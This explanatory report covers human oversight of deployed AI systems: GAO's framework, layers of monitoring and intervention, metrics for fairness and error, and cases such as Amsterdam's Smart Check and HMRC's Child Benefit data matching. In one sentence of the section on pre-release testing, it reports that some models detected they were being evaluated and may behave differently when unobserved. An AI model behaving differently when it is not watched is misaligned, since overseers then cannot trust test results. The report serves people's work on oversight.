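# Human oversight of the ethical behaviour of deployed AI systems

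## What human oversight of a deployed AI system is, and what the GAO framework asks for

Human oversight of a deployed AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system in real use and intervening to reduce harm. The system includes the model, the software around it, the staff who act on its outputs and the procedures they follow. Anyone assigned this work is an overseer, whether a data analyst who watches monthly totals or a compliance officer who compares them with the law. An overseer who checks outputs one case at a time is a reviewer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives one of the fuller accounts of what oversight should include in its accountability framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

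For an overseer, a deployed AI system behaves ethically when its outputs, and their effects on people, observably conform to the organisation's stated values, people's rights and the law. A case GAO retells shows that an overseer can establish unfairness without knowing the system's motives. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, examined a model that scored US patients so that the sickest could receive extra care. They compared patients' scores with their health and found that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score, so fewer of them were selected for extra care. This happened because the developers, who had left race out of the model, used spending on health care as a stand-in for need, and Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs.

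A drawback of this definition is that overseers can hold outputs only to a written standard, and organisations may write vague or undemanding ones. Experts GAO consulted pointed out that fairness can be defined and measured differently depending on a programme's purpose. Organisations still have to choose among the definitions and measures that law and rights allow.

### Why tests before release are not enough

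In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for monitoring AI systems after release. Developers mostly test in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a test shows only some of their possible behaviour. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not being tested. Monitoring after release is therefore meant to confirm that the system works reliably in real conditions, track unforeseen outputs and drift, and find unexpected consequences of using the system in a new or changing setting.

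Conditions can also change after a system has passed every test. One of GAO's experts said that a model trained on 2019 traffic patterns might have been useless in 2020, once the pandemic had emptied the roads. Overseers distinguish data drift, a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with the training data, from model drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes that the system predicts.

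Amsterdam saw a gap between tests and use with Smart Check, a model that picked out applications for social assistance that seemed to need investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The city listed "equivalence" among the approach's advantages, based on its own analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that followed the project closely, early tests showed ethnic bias, and the city corrected the model. The city also brought in consultants and academics, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan. When the city piloted the model on real applicants, it was still biased and did no better than the caseworkers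 it was meant to replace. The remaining problems included bias against women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The city shelved the model in the autumn of 2024.

The evidence here is better than most press investigations have. European data-protection law barred the city from handing over applicants' scores, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. A single pilot cannot show how often corrected models fail in use, but few authorities have been able to find out. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a companion piece by Lighthouse Reports, reports that Rotterdam admitted it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency, CNAF, admitted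 it had never audited its model for bias.

Smart Check also had a person checking its selections, but that could not have been enough to catch its bias. The bias lay in the pattern of who got flagged, and a caseworker reading one applicant's file could not see that pattern. Someone had to look at many files together.

### Monitoring, intervention and three layers

That difference between watching cases and watching patterns is central to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The framework defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not overseeing the system, since nobody assigned or trained them to look.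 Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Human oversight has two parts, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour and outputs, individually or in aggregate, with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. When monitoring reveals a risk, people assess it and decide how to respond. They may intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone more senior, or having the system retrained or redesigned. They then continue monitoring to see whether the intervention worked.

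Organisations can easily separate monitoring from the power to intervene. An analyst may see on a dashboard that a system wrongly flags one group more often than another but have no power to stop it, while the manager who could suspend the system may never see the dashboard. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

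They divide oversight into at least three layers, and illustrate them with a hospital tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage.

In real-time oversight, a person rejects or changes (overrides) individual wrong outputs before they do damage. For example, a radiologist reads a patient's scan, sees that the AI tool has missed a bleed or marked one that is not there, and corrects the report.

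Systemic oversight covers the tool's record over many patients. A senior radiologist audits past diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift. If a pattern of errors emerges, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Developers may retrain the tool.

Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to require that the model be retrained. Gaube and colleagues describe this layer, like the first, as real-time monitoring, which doesn't quite fit reports that patients make afterwards. Its purpose sets this layer apart more than its speed does.

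The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who keeps overriding the same kind of mistake should tell the people in the systemic layer, who can address the cause. They in turn can detect patterns that no single scan would reveal, such as whether the tool misses more bleeds in women than in men. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of what overseers monitor over days or weeks of aggregate data.

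The framework came out of expert discussion and was tested only lightly, by turning it into a template and filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring exercise exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps in a plan, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that use it do less harm.

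### How GAO built its framework, and what is in it

As an auditor, GAO asked how an outsider could verify that an organisation was using AI responsibly, given that the inner workings of many systems are hard to understand or are a vendor's secret. In September 2020 it convened a two-day forum of 23 experts from 20 organisations, including federal programme managers, auditors, academics, company representatives and civil liberties advocates. It also conducted 34 interviews, some of them with officials from 15 federal agencies, departments and inspectors general's offices. It reviewed 68 publications, of which 58 came from a search of work published between January 2013 and the summer of 2020 and ten were recommended by experts.

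GAO compiled a list of practices from this material. It counted a practice as "key" only if at least two independent sources considered it important when an organisation puts AI to use. GAO also applied its professional judgement and sent the draft to the forum's participants for comment.

The two-source rule excludes practices that only one expert favours. It is still a low bar, and it measures agreement that a practice matters, not evidence that the practice reduces harm. The outside check was not very independent, since the people who commented on the draft had supplied some of the testimony behind it. The literature search also ended before today's language models existed. These limits don't make the practices wrong, but support for them has to come from later evidence.

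The GAO framework groups 31 practices under four principles. Governance (nine practices) covers goals, roles, stated values, staff skills, risk management and compliance with the law. Data (eight) covers the information used to build and run the system. Performance (nine) covers whether the system and each of its components produce results consistent with the programme's objectives. Monitoring (five) covers whether the system stays reliable and relevant over time. For each practice, GAO supplies questions to ask and evidence for an auditor to collect. Eight of the practices relate most directly to oversight after release.

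| Practice | What the organisation does | Evidence an auditor collects |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 Metrics | Defines measures of the whole system's performance that are precise, consistent and reproducible | Performance plans, specifications and the metrics themselves |
| 3.8 Bias | Looks for biases, inequities and other social harms that result from the system | Performance outcomes, and records of attempts to reduce bias |
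| 3.9 Human supervision | Decides how much human involvement the system needs, and writes procedures for it | Procedures, test plans and assessments of how work divides between people and system |
| 4.1 Planning | Plans continuous or routine monitoring, at a stated frequency | Monitoring plans and schedules |
| 4.2 Drift | Sets the range of data drift and model drift that it will accept | Documents that give the range and the reasons for it |
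| 4.3 Traceability | Records what monitoring found and what it corrected | Monitoring results and logs of changes and versions |
| 4.4 Ongoing assessment | Checks regularly that the system is still useful in current conditions | Internal and outside evaluations |
| 4.5 Scaling | Identifies the conditions, if any, for using the system more widely | Evaluations, and correspondence about assumptions and limits |

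Metrics come first because the other practices depend on them. A metric is a defined quantity, computed the same way each time, that shows how far a system meets a goal or constraint. GAO asks whether an organisation's metrics reflect ethical and legal constraints as well as its objectives. In Practice 3.8, GAO also notes that good overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated in particular groups. It suggests measuring accuracy for each demographic group and involving the communities that the system affects.

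GAO's monitoring practices largely involve deciding in advance how often to check a system and how much drift to accept. The frequency depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and how quickly circumstances change. GAO contrasts a system that recognises images of an object, whose appearance seldom changes, with one that detects phishing emails, whose senders change their tactics to avoid detection. The acceptable range of drift should also reflect the risk, and a component that moves outside it may need retraining. Under practice 4.3, an organisation records each deficiency, the correction and the correction's effect on the output, so that an auditor can later see how often the system needed fixing and whether the fixes helped.

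Practices 4.4 and 4.5 cover whether an organisation should be using the system at all, or using it in a particular place, which routine monitoring can miss. GAO wants organisations to consider metrics for deciding when to retire a system. It also reports a warning from its forum that a system that succeeds in one region may fail in another. For instance, many medical systems are first developed to solve a problem at one health care provider, with that provider's patients, and can introduce bias when others adopt them.

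GAO acknowledges that the framework does not specify exact criteria or an acceptable level of performance, because many of those depend on the use, and that not every practice applies to every system. An agency can therefore follow practice 4.2 and still choose a range so wide that the system never triggers an alert. An auditor would have to judge the agency's reasons for choosing that range, as GAO later had to judge an agency's records when it audited an AI tool at the Department of Homeland Security.

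### In, on and out of the loop

Under Practice 3.9, the organisation decides how much human supervision to use. GAO advises more supervision when the consequences are greater, for example when outputs affect civil rights and liberties. It describes the options using three terms from a governance framework that Singapore published in 2020.

With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person makes the final decision. GAO's examples are tools that suggest treatments for cancer, sepsis or stroke to a clinician, who decides on the patient's care. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person supervises and can take over when something unexpected happens. For example, during a journey a satellite navigation system guides the driver along the chosen route, and the driver can change its settings if there is a traffic jam. With the human out of the loop, the system executes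 its decisions and nobody can override them. GAO's example is Mayhem, which searches software for flaws that hackers could exploit and writes the repairs itself. Mayhem won a 2016 contest run by the US military research agency DARPA.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these should not be read as a ranking with the person in the loop as the safest choice. They replace the image of a loop with a causal test of whether the process would produce an output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If it would, but the person can stop or change the result, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A benefits agency has a gate if staff must approve each rejection, and a switch if rejections go out automatically after staff have had a day to object, although the two may look much alike on a screen.

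The test concerns only the person's position, so somebody can meet it without exercising any judgement. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop, because no decision goes out without the click, but the clerk prevents no harm. Oversight in Baum and Laux's sense requires an overseer who is prepared for the task, able to monitor the system consciously, and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. Somebody who meets those conditions from outside the chain of decisions may protect people better than somebody inside it who approves cases without thought.

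The argument is sound but limited, because it compares an effective supervisor who can intervene with an ineffective approver. A conscientious approver might do better than either. The two arrangements also fail in different ways. If the approver is absent, nothing goes out, which is safer for a proposed penalty but worse for an urgent payment. If the supervisor is absent or inattentive, every error goes through. Baum and Laux acknowledge that supervising from outside requires sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. A person's position therefore does not by itself determine how much protection they provide, and an organisation has to find out which errors its reviewers catch. One of GAO's experts suggested a high level of human supervision as an option where tests cannot give enough confidence in a system, but this works only if the supervisors notice the errors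 that the tests would have found.

In Baum and Laux's account, a system can also have overseers when humans are out of the loop for each single decision, which makes the third category less strict. Emergency braking in an autonomous car happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but people can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. People may also review a system's logs every week and change how it behaves from then on. Both are forms of on-the-loop involvement, and both fit the systemic layer better than the real-time one.

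The same person is often both gate and overseer. A radiologist, for example, must sign the report and is also supposed to notice when the tool is failing. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles, because a person who works with a system all day may lose critical distance and is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. Where an organisation cannot separate the roles, they recommend an independent overseer in the systemic or compliance layer. In a benefits agency, this could be an analyst who decides no claims and studies how often caseworkers disagree with the system.

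## Turning goals and ethical constraints into metrics

An analyst monitoring a benefits system from outside the chain of decisions needs to know what to count and how high the count can go before someone must act. A promise to treat applicants fairly does not define either. GAO calls for specific, measurable goals and asks auditors to check whether they make clear what the organisation intends to achieve, who will achieve it, how and by when. Turning such goals into metrics is still difficult, and practitioners at NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear exactly what to monitor, or how.

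### Seven steps from a goal to a metric

An organisation can turn a goal into a metric in seven steps. It states the goal, names the harm that could follow if the goal is not met, chooses a quantity that tracks the harm, finds a data source, sets a threshold, names a responsible person and decides what that person must do once the metric crosses the threshold. GAO asks about most of these steps, but in different parts of its framework.

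The table applies the steps to an invented benefits agency that receives 20,000 applications a month. Its model flags applications that look irregular, meaning the applicant may not be entitled to the money. The agency holds the payment on each flagged application until an investigator checks it.

| Step | Catching irregular applications | Sparing legitimate applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay only people who are entitled | Pay entitled families on time |
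| Possible harm | Lost public money, and debts for people who must repay | Weeks without income for a family that did nothing wrong |
| Measurable quantity | Share of irregular applications that the model flags | Share of legitimate applications that the model flags |
| Data source | Investigators' findings, plus checks on a random sample of unflagged applications | The same |
| Threshold | Below 70% | Above 5% |
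| Responsible person | Head of investigations | Head of claims |
| Required action | Examine the missed cases and report within a month on whether to retrain the model | Pay flagged applicants while investigations continue, until the rate is back under 5% |

The harm comes before the quantity because an agency that starts from the data it already holds is prone to the streetlight effect, which means searching where data are easy to get, whether or not the problem lies there. Participants in the NIST workshops named this as a problem in monitoring. The benefits agency probably has excellent records of money recovered and none of missed rent. The last two steps matter just as much, because a metric protects people only if someone has to act on it. Some of the same participants did not know what the plan was after monitoring had detected an anomaly.

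According to GAO, a metric should be precise, consistent and reproducible. "Wrong flags" is not yet precise, because it leaves open whether an application with a harmless typing error counts as irregular. A metric is consistent if its definition stays fixed. If in March the agency started counting withdrawn applications as irregular, its rate of wrong flags would fall without any family being better off. A metric is reproducible if a second analyst with the same records gets the same figure. Amsterdam could not fully replicate its own results when it re-ran parts of its analysis of Smart Check, its welfare model, according to Lighthouse Reports.

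A metric can pass all three tests and still be the wrong one, so GAO also asks how the organisation justifies its choice given its goals and constraints.

A goal is something to increase, while a constraint is a limit that must hold however well the system does on its goals. The benefits agency tries to catch as many irregular applications as it can, provided that it flags no more than 5% of legitimate ones. If it merged the two into a single score, catching more irregular applications could make up for wrongly flagging too many legitimate ones. Organisations often don't settle whether such trade-offs are acceptable. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's internal documents listed the aims of investigating fewer applicants, rejecting a higher share of those investigated, avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming caseworkers. The list doesn't specify whether a large enough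 gain in efficiency would excuse some bias. The results didn't settle the question either, because the model disappointed on both efficiency and bias.

### Counting the errors

The benefits agency's applicants fall into two groups, A and B. Each application is either irregular or legitimate, and the model either flags it or does not, which gives four possible results.

| Result in one month | Group A | Group B | Total |
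|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (irregular, flagged) | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| False positives (legitimate, flagged) | 760 | 475 | 1,235 |
| False negatives (irregular, not flagged) | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| True negatives (legitimate, not flagged) | 14,440 | 3,325 | 17,765 |
| All applications | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The model raises 1,985 flags in all. Analysts combine the four counts into several standard metrics, which differ mainly in what they divide by.

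| Metric | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all applications that the model gets right | (750 + 17,765) / 20,000 | 92.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged applications that are irregular | 750 / 1,985 | 37.8% |
| Recall | Share of irregular applications that the model flags | 750 / 1,000 | 75.0% |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate applications that the model flags | 1,235 / 19,000 | 6.5% |

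More than six in ten of the system's flags are wrong, which a manager who hears "92.6% accurate" may not realise. Accuracy is high because 95% of applications are legitimate and the model passes most of them. A model that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate and catch nothing. The totals also don't show that Group B, which makes up a fifth of applicants, receives 475 of the 1,235 wrong flags.

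Metrics with similar names can measure quite different quantities. Amsterdam chose to track the "false positive share", which divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants in a group by all applicants in that group, including those whose applications did need investigation. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for the city's first model, this share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality. The false positive rate, which divides the same number by only the applicants whose applications needed no investigation, was 43.9%. An alarm set at 20% would have gone off for the false positive rate but not for the false positive share.

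The benefits agency could not fill in its table from ordinary records. Investigators establish the ground truth for flagged applications, but nobody looks into the other 18,015, so the agency would not know about the 250 missed cases unless it also investigated a random sample of unflagged applications. Even for flagged cases, it learns the result only when the investigation closes. Rao and colleagues report that ground truth after release is often delayed, costly or unavailable, which is one reason organisations fall back on figures that are quicker to collect.

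### What a wrong flag costs

Accuracy weights every error equally. When the agency misses an irregular application, it pays money to somebody who was not entitled to it. A wrong flag delays a family's payment, and the family may borrow or fall behind on rent. The investigation can also do harm. Amsterdam's investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports found in its work on such systems that people can experience this as stressful or even traumatising.

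Suppose that each missed irregular application costs the benefits agency $900 on average, and that it values the harm of a wrong flag at $300. This example ignores investigators' pay and assumes that they recognise every irregular application they look into. With the model, the month's errors cost 250 × $900 + 1,235 × $300, or $595,500. With no flags at all, the agency would miss all 1,000 irregular applications, at a cost of $900,000, so the model is worth using. But if the agency values the harm of a wrong flag at $600, the model's errors cost $966,000, and the agency would do better to switch it off. The model makes the same errors in both cases, with an accuracy of 92.6%, but it stops being worth using once the agency values the harm of a wrong flag at more than about $547.

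The same reasoning gives the cut-off, the score above which the model should flag an application, which is separate from the threshold at which a person must act. If an application has probability *p* of being irregular and a wrong flag does harm *h*, flagging it is worthwhile when *p* × $900 exceeds (1 − *p*) × *h*. The cut-off is therefore *h* / (*h* + $900), which is 25% when the harm is $300 and 40% when it is $600.

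The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, and often they aren't. Amsterdam investigated applicants who scored above 0.56. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low for real applicants, so the model flagged too many of them. Although a higher cut-off would not have removed the bias, Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have raised it.

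Cost weighting is limited because it treats everything as tradeable. A high enough weight on missed fraud would justify delays for any number of families. An agency that accepts a constraint first rules out some options, then uses the weights only to choose among the rest.

### When the metric stands in for something else

So far the agency has counted what it cares about directly. Organisations often cannot do this, so they use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to obtain and usually rises and falls with the one they care about. The US health-care model that used spending as a proxy for need is the best-documented case of a proxy failing, because the researchers had the model's scores, its inputs and the patients' later outcomes.

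In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for a programme of extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers first compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers then compared the patients' later costs and found almost no disparity. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. An overseer whose metric was the accuracy of cost predictions would therefore have passed the model. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic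 illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. A model that predicted cost correctly was therefore bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

A better target would have put forward more Black patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That widely quoted figure is an upper estimate of what a hospital could achieve, because the simulation used health records from the year being predicted, which no model has in advance. A second experiment, in which the researchers trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes, is a better guide. None of the models used race as an input. Black patients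 made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up. The health model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with a top group that accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model, so a hospital that compared the two on cost would have wrongly chosen the cost model.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

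Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turn this experience into a procedure. The overseer finds out which decision the model informs and writes down the model's ideal target, which is what it should predict to inform that decision. The overseer then identifies the actual target, the exact variable the model predicts, which may take persistence. In the playbook's example, the team that uses the tool can say only that it predicts "risk", and the developer's promotional material reveals that "risk" means medical spending over the next year. If the two targets differ, the overseer checks whether people from different groups with the same score have the same real need. Routine performance checks will not expose a wrong target, because the model may predict it perfectly. In their work with dozens of organisations, mostly in health care, the researchers found wrong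 targets far more often than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups.

Software may help with the comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper on the health-cost problem, reports that a statistical measure could identify the least biased of three candidate outcomes from the records of only 1,024 patients, although a person still had to propose the candidates.

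A benefits agency wants to find irregular applications, but a model trained on past investigations learns which applications caseworkers used to find suspicious. Amsterdam built its training data this way and admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect some groups, the model could learn to flag those groups more often, and this would raise its measured accuracy.

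### Metrics that were met while the goal was missed

A recent British scheme used simple data matching rather than a trained model, but the problem with its metrics would be the same for a trained model. In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, began comparing Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find parents who seemed to have left the country, and suspended their payments. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC estimated a return on investment of 14:1, well above the minimum of 3:1 that the government usually expects from such work.

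By April 2026, however, HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims, or roughly 14,000, were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. Precision was therefore at most 41%. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants. The auditors observed that HMRC's performance metrics had focused on compliance outcomes, and their head, Gareth Davies, judged that the first rollout had not struck the right balance between detecting fraud and managing the effects on claimants. Savings also fell short, at an estimated £60 million against the £128 million first assumed for the year, though HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries in October to deal with the problems.

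To remedy this, HMRC now contacts parents first and gives them a month to confirm that they still live in the country before it suspends payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. Each wrong match therefore does far less harm, although the matching is no more accurate. In the invented agency, a similar change might reduce the harm of a wrong flag from $600 to $300, which is enough to turn a harmful system into a useful one.

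Amsterdam's metrics failed in another way, because the results on past applications did not hold for new ones. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the national Algorithm Register that the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate, and that fewer people would face needless checks. When the city used the model on every incoming application, the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

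Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people are under pressure to improve it. If the benefits agency rewarded its staff for precision alone, they could raise the cut-off until the model flagged only 100 blatant cases, of which 90 were irregular. Precision would rise from 38% to 90%, but recall would fall from 75% to 9%. Gaming a metric is harder when it is paired with another that tends to worsen as the first improves. There is no sign that anyone at HMRC gamed the figures, but a ratio of savings to spending does not count the harm to a family that goes without its money.

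### Who should set the thresholds

An analyst can work out that a 5% limit on the false positive rate lets the agency wrongly hold up to 950 payments a month, but can't determine from the data whether 950 is acceptable. A stricter limit would leave more losses with taxpayers, and a looser one would put more of the burden on applicants who did nothing wrong and who get little in return. Choosing between them is partly a moral decision, and so is setting the cost of a family's wait at $300 or $600. An average also hides the difference between households with and without savings.

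The decision therefore belongs with a senior official who answers for the whole programme, within legal limits. Leaving it to the data team treats a policy choice as a technical one, and accepting a vendor's default cut-off leaves the choice to a company that bears none of the consequences. The head of investigations should not be the only person to set the limit on wrong flags, because their success may depend on money recovered. GAO asks organisations to define their tolerance for risk and to involve lawyers, civil liberties specialists and people whom the system may affect. The playbook similarly calls for a named executive to take responsibility, with a committee that includes patients.

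Consulting claimants is easier than giving them influence. Amsterdam ran its pilot despite welfare recipients' criticism. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, on research into benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. The researchers call for vulnerable groups to take part in designing such systems. An agency that follows this advice should be prepared for participants to reject every threshold because they object to using the model at all, an objection that adjusting the numbers cannot resolve.

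Whoever decides on the threshold should record it, and the reasons for it, before the first results come in. The benefits agency's false positive rate is 6.5%, and after seeing that figure the agency could easily decide that 7% was acceptable. If it has already recorded a 5% limit, the head of claims has to start paying flagged applicants while their investigations continue.

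## Choosing which outputs a person reviews, and when

The benefits agency has ten caseworkers, who can each spend 130 hours a month investigating applications. Their combined 1,300 hours allow 39 minutes for each of the model's 1,985 flags, but just under four minutes for each of the 20,000 applications, which is too little to check anyone's income. The agency would need about 100 caseworkers to give every application 39 minutes. It therefore has to choose which applications people review, and whether they review them before or after the decision takes effect.

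If the model raised twice as many flags, perhaps because someone lowered the cut-off, the caseworkers would have less than 20 minutes for each. If they kept taking 39 minutes, they would finish only half of each month's flags. After three months the backlog would be three months' work, with families' payments on hold throughout. Whoever changes the cut-off therefore also decides how carefully caseworkers check each flag, or how long applicants wait.

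### How much review a decision needs

The right degree of review depends partly on how severe a wrong decision would be and how easily someone could reverse it, since these affect whether a person should check the decision in advance. It also depends on whether a person can do so, given how many decisions there are and how fast they take effect.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time so that companies can try out AI products. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it grows less willing to test a medical use as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo.

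The benefits agency can try to recover a wrong payment, but wrongly holding a payment can lead to an eviction that releasing the money later does not undo. Reviewing holds in advance is therefore more important than reviewing payments in advance, yet the agency places holds automatically and investigates afterwards. A caseworker could instead spend five minutes checking each flag before the hold begins, which would use about 165 of the 1,300 hours. Or the agency could make the decision to hold a payment easier to reverse, as HMRC did when it began giving parents a month to reply before suspending Child Benefit.

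When a wrong decision would do severe harm and decisions come too fast for anyone to check, the organisation has to narrow what the system may decide. Utah set such limits on Nolla Health, a company whose AI has prescribed acne treatments in the state since October 2026. The AI may choose only from low-risk medicines that patients apply to the skin. Fixed rules, known as hard stops, block patients or refer them to a physician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

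### Every output, or only the flagged ones

Reviewing every output suits systems that make few decisions, each with serious consequences. A reviewer with enough time can catch both the system's misses and its false alarms. The benefits agency's caseworkers had only four minutes per case, which was not enough to do this. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of correct outputs in a row may also start approving every output.

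Reviewing every output can also miss some of a system's decisions. In the first stage of Nolla's pilot, physicians must review every prescription the AI generates. A patient whom the AI wrongly turned away has no prescription to review, so someone would have to find that error another way, such as through the logs of hard stops that the company reports to the state.

When volumes are larger, an organisation may review only the outputs that the system flags, as the benefits agency does. Reviewers then spend their time where problems are most common, but they miss the 250 irregular applications among the 18,015 that the agency's system did not flag (1.4%).

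The caseworkers would also not notice if that number grew. Suppose some applicants start using a new kind of forged payslip that the model cannot recognise, and 250 more irregular applications get through each month. The model still raises 1,985 flags, 750 of them correct, so its precision stays at 37.8%. Recall falls from 75% to 60%, well below the agency's threshold of 70%, but the agency cannot calculate recall without knowing how many irregular applications the model missed. Retraining the model on caseworkers' findings would not help, because those findings contain no examples of the new forgery.

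### When the system asks for help

Another method is deferral, in which the system decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a person. Typically the system gives each output a confidence score, and the organisation decides which range of scores goes to a reviewer. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Detecting the system's errors is harder, and getting the person and system to do better together than either would alone is hardest. Even a handover works only if the person understands the situation well enough to continue.

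The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person. A system may continue even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its designers have built an explicit mechanism for deferring. In one of the EDPS's examples, a system that reviews documents for welfare claims should alert a person when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared, or when an applicant's hardship is undocumented. A simple rule can detect the income conflict by comparing two figures, without a confidence score.

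If a system defers to a person only when it is unsure, the person does not see its confident errors. EDPS cites a symptom checker, supplied by Babylon Health to a British general practice service, that failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A tool that rates a heart attack as minor gives no signal that a doctor should step in.

Accurate scores do not solve this problem. Suppose the benefits model correctly gave each unflagged application a 1.4% probability of being irregular. About 250 of the 18,015 unflagged applications would still be irregular, though none would look doubtful on its own.

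A system can also defer too often. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews patients' existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI judged renewal inappropriate in 28% of cases, and that physicians considered 31% of the resulting escalations overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals.

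That would spare patients some needless delay, but it might let through renewals that the AI had been right to escalate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But the companies pay for the physicians' time, so they would seem to save money when they escalate less.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

If the benefits agency investigates a random sample of 600 of the 18,015 unflagged applications, it should find about eight irregular ones. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0139 × 0.9861 / 600), or about 0.9 percentage points. The agency could then conclude with 95% confidence that about 0.5% to 2.3% of unflagged applications are irregular, or roughly 80 to 420 a month.

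That range, from one month's sample, is too wide for the agency to tell whether recall is above the 70% threshold, because recall would be 90% with 80 missed cases and 64% with 420. Six months of samples, or 3,600 applications, would narrow the range for recall to between 70% and 81%, if neither the model nor the applications had changed over that time.

At 39 minutes each, 600 investigations a month would occupy three of the ten caseworkers, who would find about one irregular application in every 72. The sample is meant to measure what the model misses, so the agency shouldn't cancel it for recovering too little money. But the investigations impose on applicants, and about 592 of the 600 applications are legitimate, so the agency should pay applicants on time while it checks, and search its own records before asking anyone for bank statements.

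If a sample contains no errors, the formula above gives a margin of zero, as if the agency had proved that there were no errors anywhere. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which says that if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if the rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no errors.

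By this rule, a clean sample of 600 would mean that fewer than 0.5% of the unflagged applications, or about 90, were irregular. A clean sample of 30 would rule out only rates above about 10%. The rule assumes reviewers notice every error in the cases they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also fails if somebody chooses the cases for convenience, because the easiest files to check may be the least likely to contain errors.

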